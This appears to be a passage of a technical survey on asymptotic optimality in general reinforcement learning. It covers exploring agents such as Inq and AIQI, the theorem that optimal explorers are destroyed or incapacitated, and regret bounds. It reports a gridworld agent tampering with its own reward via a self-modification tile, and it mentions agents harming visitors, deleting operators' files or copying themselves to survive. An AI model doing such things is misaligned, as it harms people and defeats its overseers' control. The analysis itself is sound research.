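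The proof depends on the entropy of the prior, which is the sum over all environments of weight × log₂(1/weight). With two equally likely environments, the entropy is 1 bit, and an agent gains 1 bit by finding out which one it is in. When the agent updates its beliefs several times, the intermediate weights cancel, because log₂(second weight / first weight) + log₂(third weight / second weight) = log₂(third weight / first weight). Since no weight can exceed 1, the expected total gain is at most the entropy, however long the agent runs. If the entropy is finite, the expected gain from further exploration must therefore eventually fall toward zero. If it is infinite, there is no such limit, and the argument no longer shows that exploration fades.

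The usual simplicity prior gives an environment whose shortest program has K bits a weight proportional to 2^(−K). Inq's prior uses 2^(−K(1+ε)) with a small positive ε, which makes its entropy finite.

Suppose that Inq currently gives an m-step expedition probability ρ. It completes the expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, so its expected gain is at least ρᵐ times the gain from a completed expedition, which in turn is at least ρ/η. Adding this up over time, and allowing for overlapping expeditions, Cohen and colleagues show that

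the expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over all steps ≤ m × η × entropy / (prior weight of the true environment).

For example, if m = 1, η = 1, the entropy is 10 and the true environment's weight is 0.001, then on average the sum of ρ² is at most 10,000 and ρ exceeds 0.1 at fewer than a million steps. The sum is finite in any case, so ρ must go to zero.

Because ρ goes to zero, the information gain from even the best m-step expedition goes to zero. This gain measures how much the hypotheses disagree with the agent's combined forecast, and the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent's forecasts for every m-step course of action must converge to the truth. If m steps cover nearly all the discount weight, the best plan under the agent's beliefs is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and the agent follows it with probability approaching 1.

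That last step needs a bounded horizon: for any tolerance, some fixed number of steps is always long enough. The proof shows that forecasts over any fixed number of steps become accurate. If the horizon grows, more distant events may start to matter faster than the agent learns to predict them. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class, but they leave the question open.

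Cohen and colleagues also compared an approximate Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in square gridworlds. Each grid had one cell that dispensed a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered it. They averaged over 50 simulations, with a discount factor of 0.99, η = 1, 600 search samples and a planning horizon of 6 steps. In 10-by-10 grids, all three agents did about equally well. In 20-by-20 grids, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis whose dispenser is more than 6 steps away, the reward is beyond its planning horizon and it moves at random. The other two agents always have an incentive to visit new cells.

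These results support information gain as a practical way to explore a small world. They don't test the limit theorem, because the agents plan only 6 steps ahead, and those steps carry only about 6% of the discount weight. Some of Thompson sampling's difficulty may come from this short planning horizon rather than from the exploration rule.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of the world

The three agents above all maintain hypotheses about the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning that the agent learns directly how much reward each action tends to lead to. Kim and Lee describe the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. They call it AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

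The designer fixes an exploration rate τ, a return horizon H, a number M of return levels, and a period N of at least H. The agent then works as follows.

1. For past steps, it calculates the return, the normalised discounted sum of the H rewards from that step on, and rounds it down to one of M levels.
2. It inserts these returns into its history at every Nth step, and updates a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors on the result. There are N such mixtures, one for each possible position of the inserted returns.
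3. For each available action, it uses the appropriate mixture to predict the return from taking that action now.
4. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

The spacing in step 2 is necessary because the agent learns each return late. The return for the previous step includes rewards the agent hasn't received yet.

The theorem says how to choose the four parameters for a given tolerance ε and discount factor γ. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the quantity ε(1 − γ)/10 is 0.0001, and the conditions are:

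- τ ≤ 0.0001.
- M ≥ 1/0.0001 = 10,000 return levels.
- H = 917, the first number of steps after which at most 0.0001 of the discount weight remains, if the designer uses the largest tail that the theorem allows.
- N ≥ 917 + log(0.02)/log(0.99) ≈ 1,306.2, so the period is at least 1,307.

The proof starts with the convergence of Bayesian predictions, which makes the agent's return forecasts accurate on its own histories. Because the agent always explores at rate τ, every short sequence of actions has some minimum probability, so the forecasts must also become accurate for short action sequences the agent doesn't take. The agent then nearly always picks the next action that would be best if it followed its present policy afterwards.

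An agent that repeatedly picks the best next action is near-optimal overall. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value at one step is at most the one-step error plus γ times the expected gap at the next step, along the route where the gap is largest. Applying this inequality 391 times, the number of steps that a period of 1,307 allows, leaves at most 0.02 for all later steps. The rounding, the cut-off at H and the random actions add at most 0.0006 per step, or at most 0.06 in the discounted sum. The remaining 0.02 of the 0.1 tolerance is for forecasting errors.

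The constant exploration rate makes this argument simple but very demanding. With two actions, a particular sequence of 391 actions may have a probability of only about 10^(−1682). The proof needs the predictor's error on the agent's own histories to fall to about that size before the bound applies. Forecasts can become good enough much sooner in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

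With the same parameters, AIQI also eventually comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on its own histories, for any prior over the environment class. So its constant exploration eventually reduces its value only slightly, even by the standard that defenders of Bayes-optimality prefer. This comparison does not count anything the agent lost before that point.

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting, an efficient method of averaging over predictors based on different lengths of recent history. They compared it with an approximation of AIXI that models the environment with the same method and searches for good plans. The tasks were a simplified poker game with three cards, a 4-by-4 grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. Each experiment used 8 random seeds. AIQI ran for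 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for 10,000.

AIQI earned more reward than the AIXI approximation for the same computing time on all three tasks. It chooses actions quickly because it doesn't search, whereas the AIXI approximation ran 200 simulations per search, or 40 in the grid. Kim and Lee reduced the AIXI approximation's running time, and its simulations in the grid, to keep the experiments manageable. They note that it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

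The experiments used settings far from those in the theorem. The period equalled the return horizon, which was 2, 4 or 12 steps depending on the task, and there were only 9 or 13 return levels. The exploration rate started at 0.999 and fell towards a minimum of 0.01. The experiments therefore show that predicting returns can work on small tasks, but they are not evidence about the limit guarantee.

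### Agents that have to predict themselves

All these proofs assume a grain of truth. For Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the prior only has to give the true environment positive weight. For AIQI, the hypotheses must include the true distribution of the agent's returns. This is a stronger requirement because those returns depend on the agent's own future actions as well as on the environment.

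This requirement is circular, because the agent's actions depend on its predictor, and the predictor must contain a correct description of the results of those actions. If the predictor is a mixture of all computable return-predictors, no program can compute it exactly, so in general no program can compute the agent's actions or the distribution of its returns. The true hypothesis can then lie outside that class. A Bayesian agent has the same difficulty when its environment contains other agents like itself.

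The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program with access to the same oracle outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold. A program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so there is no contradiction.

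Kim and Lee let the class contain all return-predictors that a program with such an oracle can estimate, and assume that such a program can also estimate the environment. It can then estimate the agent's policy and the distribution of the agent's returns, so the class contains a correct predictor of those returns. The agent must break ties between equally good actions at random, for the same reason that the oracle must sometimes answer at random.

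No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but Leike constructs one that is limit computable: for each question, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell in general when they have settled. In Leike's construction, agents based on Thompson sampling learn to predict one another in any computable multi-agent environment. They converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for groups of AIQI agents.

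The circularity also affects Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Hayashi and Takahashi explain in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) that Self-AIXI replaces AIXI's search through future plans with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps one set of weights over environments and another over policies, and raises the weight of the policies that best predicted its past actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will later act as its model of itself predicts.

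Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Following a critique by Cole Wyeth, Kim and Lee say that the proof makes unjustified assumptions. The agent's forecasts become accurate on the histories it generates, but to choose well it also needs accurate forecasts for actions it rarely or never takes. The proof assumed a condition on such actions.

Kim and Lee repair the result by making the agent take a random action with constant probability τ. Its histories then include every action, and the argument for AIQI carries over almost unchanged. The argument needs no condition beyond the grain of truth, which here covers both the environment and the agent's own policy. The repaired theorem gives near-optimality only within a tolerance that depends on τ, and it doesn't apply to the original agent, which has no random exploration. Hayashi and Takahashi take the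 original convergence claim as a premise when they argue that universal agents seek control over their environment, so their argument has the same gap.

### Matching the agent to the assumptions

The table compares the agents. The theorem about environments that punish a given program implies that none of them is computable if the class contains all computable environments. However, Leike gives a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable.

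| Agent | Guarantee | Horizon | What the hypotheses must include | Computable versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | In mean; not strong; weak is open | Any | The true environment | Approximations in gridworlds |
| BayesExp | Weak | Never shrinks; grows more slowly than time | The true environment, with a finite-entropy prior | Approximations in gridworlds |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded | The true environment, with a finite-entropy prior | Exact for finite classes; approximations in gridworlds |
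| AIQI | Strong within ε | Bounded | The distribution of its own returns | Approximation with context trees |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | Strong within ε | Bounded | The true environment and its own policy | None tested |

Inq has the strongest guarantee, but its theorem, like AIQI's, doesn't apply under a growing horizon. This is a problem for a designer who also wants sublinear regret, which requires a recoverable environment. Except in special cases such as bandits, environments are recoverable only under a growing horizon. The machine that takes 100 steps to repair is one example.

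Thompson sampling works with a growing horizon, so it has sublinear regret with the repairable machine, although its guarantee looks weaker than Inq's. BayesExp also allows a growing horizon, but it is only weakly optimal, so the regret theorem for recoverable environments doesn't cover it.

Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be optimal under some hypothesis to which it still assigns positive probability, so it may never learn what other actions do. BayesExp and Inq seek information whether or not it could lead to reward. This eventually gives them accurate forecasts for every course of action within their horizon, but they will also run experiments that are not optimal under any hypothesis, including ones that may do permanent damage.

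## Checking what exploration does where some mistakes are permanent

An agent that must learn the effect of every course of action will eventually try the ones that destroy it. Leike observed in 2016 that an agent in a world with traps either gets caught in one or fails to be asymptotically optimal. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about agents whose guarantee covers all computable environments, and the theorem applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction.

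### Contexts, events and opportunities

Consider a delivery robot in a building with a staircase. The theorem describes the robot's situation with three terms.

A context is a set of finite histories, and the agent is in the context whenever its history so far belongs to the set. One example is the set of histories in which the camera now shows the top of the stairs. A context is decidable if a program can determine, for any finite history, whether it belongs to the context.

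An event is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's entire run belongs to the set. "The robot falls down the stairs at some point" and "the robot falls only finitely often" are both events, although no finite history could confirm the second.

An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a decidable context that occurs infinitely often,
- a computable deterministic policy,
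- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε above zero,

such that following the policy for k steps from that context would always cause the event with probability at least ε. For the fall, the context could be the top of the stairs and the policy "drive forward", with k = 3 and ε = 0.5. If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible". Roughly, the agent then stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it.

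The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It rules out near-maximal rewards forever:

lim sup V(h) < 1 with probability 1.

The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Suppose its reward is 1 on 99 of every 100 steps and 0 on the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value never exceeds 0.995, so the assumption holds.

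An agent that can tamper with its own rewards may be in an environment that violates the assumption. Aslanides put a Bayesian agent in a gridworld with a reward dispenser and a tile that let the agent modify itself. Once the tile was within its six-step planning horizon, the agent stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile. After it reached the tile, everything it perceived gave the maximum reward, so it no longer had any incentive to do anything useful.

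Cohen and colleagues point out that designers could give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and build it to recognise this. The agent could then stop exploring, but its policy would in effect be fixed. They add, without proof, that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if such a "heaven" is available.

### Why a strongly optimal agent tries everything

The main step towards the theorem is the Try Everything lemma. It applies to any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps m. If No Heaven holds, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy for m consecutive steps from that context.

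Suppose the robot reaches the top of the stairs infinitely often but edges forward one step on only two of these occasions, surviving both. A second environment matches the true one until the robot edges forward for the third time, then gives a reward of 1 at every time step. A program can simulate the true environment and count to three, so the second environment is computable and the robot's guarantee covers it.

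The robot never makes a third attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. Under the No Heaven assumption, its value in the true environment eventually stays below some number less than 1, say 0.9. Its value in the second environment approaches its value in the true one, because in runs where the robot never tries again, the probability of another attempt goes to zero. But edging forward at the top of the stairs is worth 1 in the second environment. The robot's value there therefore falls short by about 0.1 or more on infinitely many occasions, which contradicts strong optimality.

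The same argument works if the robot stops after any other number of attempts, including none. The probability of stopping after exactly n attempts is zero for each n, so the probability of ever stopping is zero too.

The proof extends to longer plans one step at a time. The robot takes the first step of a plan infinitely often, so it is infinitely often in the position of having just taken that step. In another computable environment, completing the second step at that point brings the maximum reward forever, so the robot must also take the second step infinitely often. The same argument applies to each later step.

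This covers plans much longer than the agent's horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a heaven that begins after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 at the start, which gives the agent no reason to begin. But an agent that has already completed 999 of the steps is one action away from a possible heaven. The induction shows that a strongly optimal agent reaches that point infinitely often and takes the last step.

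### From trying everything to destruction

The theorem is that if No Heaven holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If the event stays accessible, then by the lemma the agent follows the relevant policy for k steps from the relevant context infinitely often. Each of these attempts causes the event with probability at least ε, so the probability that the event still hasn't happened after N non-overlapping attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

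Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible instead of happening, they call the agent incapacitated. These two outcomes give the paper its title, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately avoid a fixed definition of destruction. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. But an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to continue on another machine after the original stops receiving rewards, and some people would say it had survived. The theorem requires only that some set of histories counts as destruction. For sceptics, they suggest the set of histories for which a particular human would answer yes with probability above 0.9 if asked at a computer terminal whether the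 agent seems to have been destroyed.

The proof holds regardless of who or what is destroyed. The event could also be the robot injuring a visitor or deleting its operator's files, provided the history contains enough information to tell whether it happened.

Agents designed for sublinear regret in environments without traps were already well known to fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality, which does not count past damage, is a much weaker requirement and still leads the agent into a trap.

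### Weakly optimal agents and Thompson sampling

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur regularly, meaning that the context occurs in a positive fraction of steps in the long run. Again under No Heaven, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. If a robot reaches the stairs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can be weakly optimal without ever driving forward there, because even if these choices are errors, the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero.

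The published proof is complete for single-step plans but has a gap for longer ones. It shows that a weakly optimal agent cannot regularly be one action short of completing a plan. Its conclusion that this happens only finitely often doesn't follow, because the agent could begin the plan infinitely often but in a vanishing fraction of steps.

A more direct argument covers plans short enough that a heaven at the end would be worth more than what the agent already earns. Suppose the agent earns 1/2 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. A heaven that begins after 68 steps is worth at least 0.99⁶⁸, or about 0.505, so an agent that regularly passes up the plan regularly falls short of the optimal value in some computable environment. At 69 steps this lower bound drops just below 1/2 and the argument fails. A weakly optimal agent may therefore avoid a danger that takes a long, unrewarding sequence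 of actions to reach.

Thompson sampling needs separate treatment because Leike and colleagues proved it optimal only in mean. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a thesis that reprints much of the cat paper, no longer calls it weakly optimal. The published theorem doesn't mention agents that are optimal in mean, but the direct argument extends to them. Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent regularly meets a context where it has stopped trying a short plan. Then, in an environment where one more try brings heaven, the agent's expected gap, averaged over time, stays above some positive number. Optimality in mean requires the expected gap to go to zero, so the agent isn't optimal in mean.

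The argument also covers agents that are strongly optimal only within a tolerance, if their value stays below 1 by more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that earns 0.8 per step has to try everything, but one that earns 0.95 doesn't have to.

### How long an exploring agent survives

The theorem doesn't say when destruction comes. That depends on how often the agent explores and how many of its options are dangerous.

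Suppose an agent has four actions, one of which always destroys it. When it exploits, it takes one of the safe actions. When it explores, it picks one of the four at random, so each exploration has a one-in-four chance of destroying it.

If the agent explores with a constant probability of 0.0001 per step, its risk of death is 0.000025 per step, and it survives for 40,000 steps on average. That exploration rate is the highest that Kim and Lee's theorem allows for a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. A tolerance of 0.01 would require a rate ten times lower, which would extend the average life to 400,000 steps.

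If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its probability of surviving T steps is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/12) × … × (1 − 1/(4T)) ≈ 0.816 / T^(1/4).

The chance of surviving a million steps is about 2.6%. Half of all runs end within the first seven steps, when the agent explores most. A designer could skip this early period by starting the schedule at t = 1,000, which would raise the chance of reaching step one million to about 18%. But the chance of survival still falls to about a tenth of its previous value each time the run becomes 10,000 times longer, so it approaches zero.

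If the agent explores with probability 1/t², the chance of surviving forever is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/16) × (1 − 1/36) × … = 2/π ≈ 64%.

This agent explores only about 1.6 times on average over its lifetime. The calculation for the fatal action applies to the other three, so the agent has at least a 64% chance of never trying a given safe action through exploration. If that action is the best one, the agent may never find out.

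| Probability of exploring at step t | Expected explorations in a million steps, if none were fatal | Chance of surviving a million steps | Chance of surviving forever | Would keep trying every action if it survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 100 | About 1 in 70 billion | 0 | Yes |
| 1/t | 14 | 2.6% | 0 | Yes |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 64% | 64% | No |

No other schedule of this kind does better. If the exploration probabilities add up to infinity, the agent would try every action infinitely often, so it is certain to die. If they add up to a finite number, the agent explores each action only finitely often, and it has no guarantee that covers all computable environments.

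An exploration probability that goes to zero is therefore not evidence of safety. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's exploration probability goes to zero, but the lemma implies that Inq still tries everything infinitely often in any environment without a heaven, unless something stops it.

The theorem and the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour both describe what happens in the limit. An owner who retires the delivery robot after ten years may never see it fall, but an owner who gives the theorem less weight for this reason should also give less weight to the guarantee.

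### Escaping through prior knowledge

The lemma assumes that, for every situation and every plan, the environment class includes an environment in which one more try brings the maximum reward forever. If a designer can exclude such environments, the lemma's conclusion need not hold.

In the example with four actions, suppose the fatal action is fatal in every environment of the class. The agent then loses nothing by avoiding it. It can explore the other three actions with probability 1/t, try each infinitely often and never die. People explore this way when they order an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant. They don't know whether they will like it, but they are confident that it isn't poisonous.

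Confidence is not enough for the formal guarantee, however, because the agent has to succeed even in an environment with a prior probability of one in a billion. It therefore has to keep testing whether it is in that environment. The theorem applies unless the designer rules that environment out entirely.

A smaller class of environments helps only if it rules out those in which the dangerous actions turn out well. Suppose the designer restricts the class to MDPs with one state besides the trap, in which each action always has the same effect. The agent can then learn what an action does by trying it once. But if any of the four actions might be the best one, the agent still has to try each of them, and trying the fatal action once traps it permanently.

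Cohen and colleagues chose the class of all computable environments because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a fully observable MDP with finitely many states. They say that if their result held only for such MDPs, one could expect the problem to go away in practice as AI advances, as one might expect of self-driving car crashes. But the theorem shows only that an agent can't have both safety and the guarantee if it lacks the knowledge it needs to avoid a particular danger. It doesn't show that an advanced agent must lack that knowledge.

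Their survey of work on safe exploration includes methods that impose such limits. Some agents take an action only if they can probably return to their current state afterward. Others move only to states that are probably similar to ones they have already seen. If these rules keep an agent away from a danger that remains accessible in an environment without a heaven, the agent can't be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Giving up that guarantee may be worthwhile, but these methods don't offer a safer way to obtain it.

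### When "inaccessible" means safe

Catt's abstract says that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, "essentially it will die". The theorem is weaker, because destruction can also become inaccessible for harmless reasons.

Suppose the building's owners put a gate at the top of the stairs. The robot can no longer fall, and it has lost nothing it needs for its deliveries. By Cohen and colleagues' definition, it is incapacitated with respect to falling. It would also be incapacitated in this sense if the owners had removed its wheels instead, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

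Cohen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. They say nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, being unable to destroy itself implies a huge loss of capacity. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves.

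This is plausible for an agent that acts freely in the open world, since almost any powerful tool can be used against its user. It is less convincing for a machine with a narrow job in a building its owners control.

A variant of the "Heaven or Hell" environment shows how benign the second outcome can be. Suppose one opening action leads to a reward of 0.9 at every step, the other leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and neither can be undone. No Heaven holds, because the reward never exceeds 0.9. An agent that happens to choose the first action always gets the highest available reward. It cannot reach hell from the second step onwards, which satisfies the theorem even though nothing bad has happened.

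The definition can also err in the opposite direction. An event counts as accessible only if the chance of causing it stays above some fixed ε. Suppose the robot can still fall, but its chance of falling halves with each approach to the stairs. That chance eventually drops below any fixed ε, so the fall counts as inaccessible even though it could happen on the next approach. "Inaccessible" therefore implies neither that the agent has lost its abilities nor that it is safe.

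### When everything happens and the agent recovers

The theorem is much less alarming in a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other. One example is the machine that breaks when the agent overloads it and takes 100 steps to repair. If its normal reward is 0.9, so that there is no heaven, a strongly optimal agent will break it infinitely often. But the agent can repair it each time, and breakdowns must become increasingly rare because the agent's value approaches the optimum.

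Limit guarantees hold only on the agent's own histories. Cohen and colleagues use "ergodicity" for the assumption that mistakes are reversible, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that under this assumption every policy can produce the same histories. That is part of the assumption's appeal.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that their result partly justifies the assumption that every mistake is reversible, because it shows how bleak an agent's prospects are without it. They also think the result makes theorems that rely on the assumption less relevant to the real world. They compare the assumption with the common one that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often fails only slightly when the real noise is different, but one designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is permanent, because its design ignores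 that possibility.

Even where the agent can always recover, "harmless" means only that the agent's own future rewards don't suffer. If the delivery robot falls onto someone, the owners can repair the robot and put it back at the top of the stairs, even if the person never recovers. The environment would be communicating in a sense that matters to the victim only if its states included the victim's health and some policy could restore it.

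### When it is sensible to stop exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality, as a Bayes-optimal agent does when it decides that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues regard this choice as reasonable and illustrate it with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

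Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step and has a button it has never pressed. The agent believes that pressing the button has a 0.01 probability of bringing a reward of 1 at every step, and will otherwise destroy the agent and end all reward. Over a million steps, the agent would earn 500,000 if it never pressed the button, compared with an average of 10,000 if it pressed it at once. A Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs never presses the button, while an agent that is strongly optimal in both environments has to press it eventually.

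If the button was good, the cautious agent forgoes 500,000 in reward in the first million steps and the same in every million after that, so its regret grows in proportion to time. It also never gets evidence that its estimate of 0.01 was wrong.

A Bayes-optimal agent isn't necessarily cautious, however. It compares expected rewards, and counts destruction only as a reward of 0. If it put the probability of a good outcome at 0.51, it would press the button and accept a 49% risk of destruction. If it were earning only 0.01 per step, it would accept any risk below 99%.

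The designer can make a Bayes-optimal agent more careful by changing the scale of the rewards. If normal operation gives a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the agent presses the button only when it is more than 99% confident of a good outcome. This doesn't help with a strongly optimal agent. It has to press the button however small the possible improvement, because if it never did, it would miss that improvement at every step.

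## Working out how long "eventually" is

A limit guarantee doesn't constrain any finite period, so an agent can meet it after a very long period of bad behaviour. Suppose an agent acts at random for a billion steps, deletes its records and then runs Inq from scratch. The environment that remains after those steps is also computable, so Inq's guarantee applies to it, and the agent is strongly optimal even if the random actions led into a trap.

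With the same change, regret stays sublinear only if the agent can recover from the random steps. In a communicating MDP, a billion random steps before UCRL2 starts add at most a billion to its regret bound. Averaged over a trillion steps, that adds at most 0.001 per step, and the average keeps falling as the agent runs longer. In the Heaven or Hell environment, where the agent cannot undo a wrong move, one random step can make the regret linear.

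### Why no general rate exists

A rate of convergence would guarantee, for example, that in every environment of the class, the gap is below 0.1 from step n onwards. No such n exists for the class of all computable environments, because in an environment that rewards a code of thirty actions, the agent's actions can have no effect until step n. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that enters the code from step n has a value of 0.99³⁰ at that step, or about 0.74. An agent that doesn't know the code can complete at most one new attempt per step, so its value, averaged over the billion or so possible codes, is less than a millionth. So for at least one code, the agent's gap at step n is about 0.74, however large n is.

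A rate that depends on the complexity of the environment fails as well. Some short programs run for a very long time before they halt, and an environment could run one in the background and accept codes only after it halts. As program length increases, the longest running time among halting programs of that length grows faster than any computable function. So no computable formula based on the length of the environment's program can give a time by which the agent will be nearly optimal.

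One option is to count the agent's bad steps, regardless of when they occur. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on this count for any class of N environments. Their algorithm, MERL, finds the policy for which two of its remaining hypotheses predict the most different values. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for one horizon and compares the reward with both predictions. It discards a hypothesis once the hypothesis's accumulated errors are too large to attribute to chance. If even the largest difference is small, MERL takes an action that is optimal under one of the remaining hypotheses.

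With normalised values, the number of steps at which MERL's gap exceeds ε is at most of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)), ignoring logarithmic factors. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives a bound of the same form for MDPs in which each action leads to at most two states, with the number of state–action pairs in place of N. The constants in the MERL theorem are so large that, for two environments, a tolerance of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, it allows roughly 2 × 10¹³ bad steps. These steps can also come late. If the two environments behave identically for the first trillion steps, the agent can't tell them apart until after that.

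Lattimore and colleagues extend the result to compact classes, in which finitely many environments approximate all the others to any given accuracy. They say that other infinite classes have no finite bound in general. Suppose an environment rewards the agent for guessing the next bit of a fixed sequence. Every sequence of a million arbitrary bits followed by zeros is computable. Any agent guesses only half of the first million bits correctly, averaged over all such sequences. The same is true of the first trillion bits if the zeros start after those, so no finite bound on the number of bad steps holds for every computable sequence.

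### Putting numbers into the UCRL2 bound

The UCRL2 bound on regret in communicating MDPs, 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)), does cover finite periods. Take S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, a diameter D of 50 and δ = 0.05, which means 95% confidence. The bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step once

T ≥ (34 · 50 · 100 / 0.1)² · 4 · log(T/0.05) ≈ 1.16 × 10¹³ · log(T/0.05),

which first holds at about T = 4.2 × 10¹⁴. An agent that acts once per second would take 13 million years to get there. Jaksch and colleagues also give a simpler formula without T on the right-hand side, which yields about 8.7 × 10¹⁴. Until about step 3.7 × 10¹², the bound exceeds T, so it allows the agent to lose all the available reward.

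Jaksch and colleagues prove a second bound, which grows only logarithmically with T but depends on g, the difference in average reward between the best and second-best policies. Its main term is 34² · D² · S² · A · log(T)/g. If g = 0.1, this term alone takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ steps to fall below 0.1 per step, which is hardly sooner than under the first bound. The improvement is greater for smaller losses. Reaching an average loss of 0.001 takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ steps under the second bound's main term, compared with 5.3 × 10¹⁸ under the first bound.

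### How far the bounds overstate the wait

Newer algorithms have better bounds, mainly because they account for how variable the outcomes are. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves regret of order √(D · Γ · S · A · T), where Γ is the largest number of states a single action can lead to. If Γ is 5, the example needs about 1,000 times fewer steps. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) removes Γ from the bound and matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of D · S = 5,000, to about 8.5 × 10¹⁰, or 2,700 years at one step per second. Both estimates are rough because they ignore constants and logarithms.

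Terms that become negligible in the limit can determine the wait in practice. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that restart every H steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound is

√(H · S · A · T) + H² · S² · A + H · √T.

With H = 50 and the same numbers of states and actions, the first term alone would fall below 0.1 per step after 2 million steps. The whole bound takes about a billion steps, almost entirely because of the middle term, which stays at 100 million however long the agent runs.

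A more extreme case is the efficient algorithm whose optimal rate applied only once T exceeded span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰, which is about 10¹⁰⁹ steps with a span of 50. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp guarantees in much of the earlier literature had been proved only above an enormous sample size, and that complete finite-time results still exist only for relatively basic settings.

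The actual wait is uncertain because the lower and upper bounds are far apart. Suppose the example has 10 actions instead of 4, so that the lower bound by Jaksch and colleagues applies. For any algorithm, there is an MDP of this size in which the expected average loss is still at least 0.01 after 112,500 steps. The UCRL2 bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.01 only after about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ steps, a trillion times as many.

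Typical MDPs are also easier than the worst one. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (Talebi and Maillard, 2018) derives a bound that depends on the variability in the particular MDP, and in some benchmarks its leading term is up to an order of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one. Simulations suggest a much larger gap between the worst-case bound and actual performance. Boone and Gaujal ran versions of UCRL2 and two related algorithms for 50,000 steps in a random MDP with five states and two actions, and the learners were already alternating between good play and lapses. For an MDP of that size, the original UCRL2 bound allows the agent to lose all the available reward for about the first 970,000 steps, even with a diameter of 1. An engineer can reasonably expect a learner to do far better than its bound, but that expectation is based on simulations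 and is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the real task.

### Losses before the agent settles

The UCRL2 bound requires a finite diameter, which rules out permanent mistakes. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) studies learning without that restriction. One of its examples of an irreversible step is a robot descending a slope too steep to climb back up.

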